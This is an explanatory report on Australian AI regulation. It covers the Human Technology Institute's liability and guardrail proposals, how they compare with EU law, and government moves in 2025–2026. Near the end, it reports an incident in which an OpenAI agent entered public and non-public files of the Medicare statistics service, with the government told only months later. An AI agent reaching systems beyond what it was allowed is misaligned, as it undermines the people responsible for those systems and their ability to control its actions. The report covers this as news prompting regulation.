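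They also proposed a rebuttable presumption, which is one that evidence can overturn. If a deployer uses AI to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, the law would presume that the deployer is liable for any unjustified harm. In the same example, the bank could avoid liability by showing that the software's developer was responsible. Company X would not have to investigate the supply chain to find out whom to sue. The Human Rights Commission had recommended a similar presumption in its 2021 report.

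The bank example also shows a problem with HTI's definition of high risk. Most of its factors concern harm to individuals, but Company X is a business. Farthing and colleagues assumed that the guardrails would apply to the bank's tool but did not explain why it was high-risk. The EU list covers credit scoring only for natural persons, so it clearly excludes the tool.

Farthing and colleagues compared their presumption with the proposed EU AI Liability Directive, but the two would help claimants in different ways. Under the directive, Company X would have to show that the bank was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output and that the output had caused the loss. A court would then presume that the fault had led to the output. HTI's presumption concerns who is responsible and would apply from the start.

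The directive never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised product liability law does cover software, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, so it would not help a business that was refused a loan. If Australia adopted HTI's presumption, some claimants could get more help than they would under EU law.

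HTI wanted regulators to enforce the guardrails as well, with powers to order changes or seek civil penalties. It did not suggest amounts for the penalties, whereas Crowe and Kapilan report that the EU can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for many breaches. Companies would have to take "reasonable steps" to comply. HTI also suggested reducing the liability of companies that complied in good faith. This would reward careful companies, but an injured person might receive less compensation. Farthing and colleagues did not specify how large the reduction should be.

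### General-purpose models

Farthing and colleagues had not reached a final view on the department's proposal to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, or on whether the computing power used in training should help identify the riskiest ones. They planned to keep discussing both questions with the government and specialists such as the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation.

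The EU uses computing power as one test of whether a model may pose systemic risk. Crowe and Kapilan explain that the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. HTI's factors would be harder to apply to such a model because they depend heavily on how people will use it. HTI's 2024 submission therefore offers little guidance on the duties for frontier companies that Albanese announced two years later.

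## Can Australian rules work with Europe's, and is Australia falling behind?

HTI wanted Australia's rules to be interoperable with the EU AI Act, but it did not want Australia to copy the Act. Rules are interoperable when they agree enough that a company can meet several countries' requirements with much the same compliance work. Companies could then reuse in Australia the work they do for European regulators.

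### The case for compatible rules

Davis and colleagues argued in 2023 that multinational companies save money when they can follow one set of compliance measures everywhere, and that some avoid markets that need special treatment. Australian companies that sell AI products in Europe must obey some EU laws whatever the Australian Parliament does, so very different rules at home would make them do compliance work twice. They also predicted that new trade agreements would probably require Australia to match the protection in key EU laws on AI, but they named no agreement with such terms.

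Shared technical standards could also bring countries' rules closer. Australians help write them at two international bodies, ISO and the IEEE Standards Association. Davis and colleagues argued that these standards increasingly act as international regulation in practice, which gives Australia some influence abroad and a reason to keep its own law consistent with them. But following ISO standards would not guarantee a match with Europe, because the EU's presumption of compliance covers only Europe's own standards. The two would match only where the European standards bodies adopt the same requirements.

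In 2024 HTI also proposed human rights law as a common base. Farthing and colleagues warned that a new Australian definition of risk would make compliance harder for companies that work in several countries. They preferred to define harm using human rights treaties, and noted that the UN already has guiding principles on what those rights require of businesses. They expected this definition to help Australian law fit with the laws of the EU, the UK, Canada and the United States, "which all take a rights-based approach".

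That description no longer fits the United States well. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* contrasts the EU's approach with the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which centred on innovation. Canada's bill did count harm to human rights, but it never became law.

HTI's legal point is stronger than its description of policy. The United States, the UK, Canada and every EU member state have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties HTI relied on, and a change in US AI policy does not affect that. But American courts do not enforce the covenant directly, and a shared treaty does not give a company a test or document that two regulators will both accept.

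Under HTI's 2024 proposals, if the company that makes the CV scanner sold it in Sydney and Munich, it could use much of the same bias testing, technical documentation and record-keeping in both places. It would still have to classify the scanner twice, under the EU's list and HTI's factors, and Australia would also require an outside audit and a retirement plan. Much of the extra work would come from HTI's attempts to protect people better than Europe does. Farthing and colleagues did not discuss how to choose between compatibility with Europe and stronger protection when the two conflict.

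Interoperability is also more relevant to how to write a law than to whether to have one. A company that already complies with European law would pay little to meet similar Australian rules, but it would pay nothing if Australia had none. HTI needed another argument for legislation, and it based part of that argument on how global companies treat Australians.

### Could Australians rely on Europe's law?

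If global companies applied EU rules everywhere, Australians would get much of the benefit without an Australian law. Companies' tendency to do this is called the Brussels Effect, and it is strongest when one strict version of a product costs less to run than several. Farthing and colleagues wrote that Australians used to benefit from it but no longer did.

Farthing and colleagues gave the example of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which let Europeans but not Australians keep their personal data out of AI training. This is good evidence that a global company can tell the two groups apart and give the choice only to Europeans. But it is weak evidence that the Brussels Effect has ended, because that would be a change over time, and one company's decision cannot show what most companies used to do or do now.

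Whether a European rule helps Australians probably also depends on the kind of rule. A company can offer an opt-out in one region only, but a correction to the product is harder to confine. Once the maker of the CV scanner has removed a bias for its European customers, it has little reason to keep selling Australians the faulty version. Australians might therefore gain from European rules on how companies build AI, yet miss out on European rights to an explanation or a refusal. For recruitment tools, nobody can test this properly until the EU duties start.

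Even where the Brussels Effect works, Australians depend on a company's choice and have no regulator to turn to if the company changes its mind. Australian law can also bind the local organisations that use foreign products. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that the Australian Federal Police had breached privacy law by using Clearview AI's facial recognition tool. Farthing and colleagues used the case to argue that deployers should have to check how a developer collected its data.

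### Was Australia falling behind?

In their August 2023 article, Santow and colleagues accused Australia of "extreme policy lethargy" on AI while the EU, North America and several Asian countries, including China, were creating legal guardrails. In their submission that month, Davis and colleagues blamed both industry and government for relying too heavily on ethics principles and other forms of self-regulation.

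They supported this with a University of Queensland and KPMG survey, in which only 35% of Australians thought existing safeguards were adequate and 34% were willing to trust AI systems from government or business. A year later, Farthing and colleagues cited an index in which only 23% of organisations had specific measures to oversee and control their AI. These figures support the complaint about self-regulation, but without the same figures for other countries, they do not show that Australia was behind.

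The comparison with other governments was fairer about effort than about results, because both the EU and Canada had only draft laws at the time. Europe has since begun enforcing duties for general-purpose models and bans on certain practices, and Australia has no general equivalent. There is not yet a similar gap for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

Santow later put more weight on finding an Australian approach than on catching up. He discussed it with Sanjay Puri on the podcast *Regulating AI*, which Mukherjee summarised for the news site The American Bazaar. The undated summary links to coverage of the AI for Good 2025 summit, so it probably appeared in 2025 or later. Mukherjee describes a world divided between risk-based regulation in the EU, a push for rapid innovation in the US and centralised control in China, and reports Santow's view that Australia should find its own place.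 Santow explained that Australians are "really practical people" who are not too constrained by ideology.

Santow's example was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which he helped to develop. He said businesses had asked for practical guidance and "no more fluffy principles". He also advised companies not to leave AI to a single specialist. He preferred a chief AI officer who works across departments, and wanted managers to listen to employees such as nurses who deal with false alarms from hospital systems.

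It is odd for Santow to take a voluntary standard as a model, because his institute had criticised self-regulation. Such a standard can guide a willing company, but it cannot make Meta offer Australians a choice. However, Mukherjee does not report that Santow had given up on binding rules, and HTI had supported both the guidance and the mandatory guardrails in 2024, so the difference from 2023 seems to be one of emphasis.

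Santow also explained on the podcast why he worries about badly designed systems. As a human rights lawyer in Sydney, he worked for an organisation that gave free legal help to young people whom police often stopped. Almost all of them had dark skin. He then learned about the Suspect Target Management Plan, an algorithmic policing tool that disproportionately flagged Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander young people. He concluded that a system meant to make policing more data-driven could "go terribly wrong at scale". If he is right, delay matters because a faulty system can affect many people before anyone corrects it.

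In July 2025, Santow discussed on another podcast, Technology & Security, why Australians remain sceptical of AI although they adopted it early, and how transparency and strong safeguards could earn their trust (*Australia’s AI future*, 2025). In an undated interview with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, he and Davis discussed where existing law falls short and how better oversight could help Australia gain from AI.

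### What did the government do in 2025 and 2026?

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". A new A$30 million AI Safety Institute was to help manage any minor legal changes for specific risks. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised to introduce "targeted laws where needed" as harms emerged.

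In the Human Technology Institute's measured public response, *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), Davis approved of the focus on workers and communities and urged the government to move quickly from commitments to action. The Lowy Institute was more critical, calling the reliance on older legislation "a structural gamble". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quoted a critic who doubted that Australia could regulate coherently without an enforceable regime for AI. The government did decide that every federal agency would have a chief AI officer, an idea that resembles Santow's advice to companies.

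Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described the national AI standards Albanese promised in July 2026 as a significant change of policy, but most of the detail was about infrastructure. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connections and use water efficiently. Companies would also need artists' permission to train AI on Australian creative work. These subjects are important, but they have little to do with the guardrails HTI had helped to refine.

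The government's other announcement that month was much closer to HTI's agenda. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included:

- a legal duty for AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform
- possible changes to consumer law to deal with surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop for people
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies
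- work with unions and employers on AI safety at work

These would mostly change existing areas of law, as HTI recommended in 2023. But several were plans to consult, examine options or develop a framework, three years after HTI asked for reform.

The OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare statistics service in June then prompted the government to move towards binding rules for the largest AI developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had entered public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government months later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on government systems was minor but called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable", according to White.

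The government began a review in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, the day it also announced the planned AI safety regulator. The reviewers wanted developers to be required to report unauthorised access, and raised possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the new standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks, and the AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical support.

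This plan and HTI's 2024 proposals deal with different problems:

| | HTI's 2024 proposals | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Developers of frontier models |
| Outside checks | Auditors for most high-risk systems, regulators for the riskiest | Independent evaluation of models |
| Reporting incidents to government | No specific recommendation | Required, and quickly |
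| Help for people whom AI harms | Easier to establish who is liable | Not among the announced measures |

In 2024, HTI had not settled its view on general-purpose models, so the government went further than HTI on the subject that became most urgent. The ten guardrails might not have helped much with the Medicare incident, since none of them expressly required anyone to report incidents to the government. This comparison relies on HTI's earlier submissions, and Santow may judge the new plan differently.

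The plan fits HTI's case for interoperability. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that does this for Europe could reuse much of the work in Australia. The main addition would be independent evaluation, which Article 55 does not itself require. How much work carries over will depend on which companies Australia defines as "frontier" and what its regulator accepts as evidence.

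### Should Australia have waited?

One argument for waiting is that regulation can keep useful products from reaching people. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the products that companies never built. Regulation may also burden small companies most, because they have fewer sales to cover the cost of lawyers and audits.

Santow says Australia doesn't have to give up innovation to get safety. "We don't need to make that trade-off," he said on *Regulating AI*, arguing that people should become more competent at developing and adopting AI. Davis and colleagues had made a similar case in 2023. The government now takes the same position, describing safety and innovation as "complementary goals" in its consumer priorities.

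This reply shows that the two aims can be compatible, but not that a particular law would make them so. Davis and colleagues accepted that poorly drafted laws can reduce innovation overall. Their argument that regulation builds trust, and so encourages people to use AI, also needs more evidence. They reported that AI use had risen steeply while trust stayed low, which suggests that many people and companies adopt AI without trusting it. Better safeguards might still lead them to use it for more important tasks, but the survey figures do not measure this.

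Europe's experience is a more concrete reason for caution. If Australia had copied the EU timetable in 2024, it would have planned for high-risk duties that Europe then postponed by 16 months. It might also have built on the AI Liability Directive, which never became law. A country that waits can avoid such mistakes and use technical standards that others have paid to develop.

But a government that waits learns little until someone else applies the rules. European regulators have yet to enforce the recruitment duties, and useful evidence about their costs and benefits will take longer still. Europe postponed the duties partly because standards were missing, so the delay does not show that the duties failed. Australia could have written its own law with a later start date for the parts that depended on those standards.

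The case for waiting is weakest for privacy, where Santow and colleagues wanted reform to start. Europe's GDPR has applied since 2018, so Australia can study years of European experience. In July 2026 the Australian government was still consulting on the second round of changes to privacy law.
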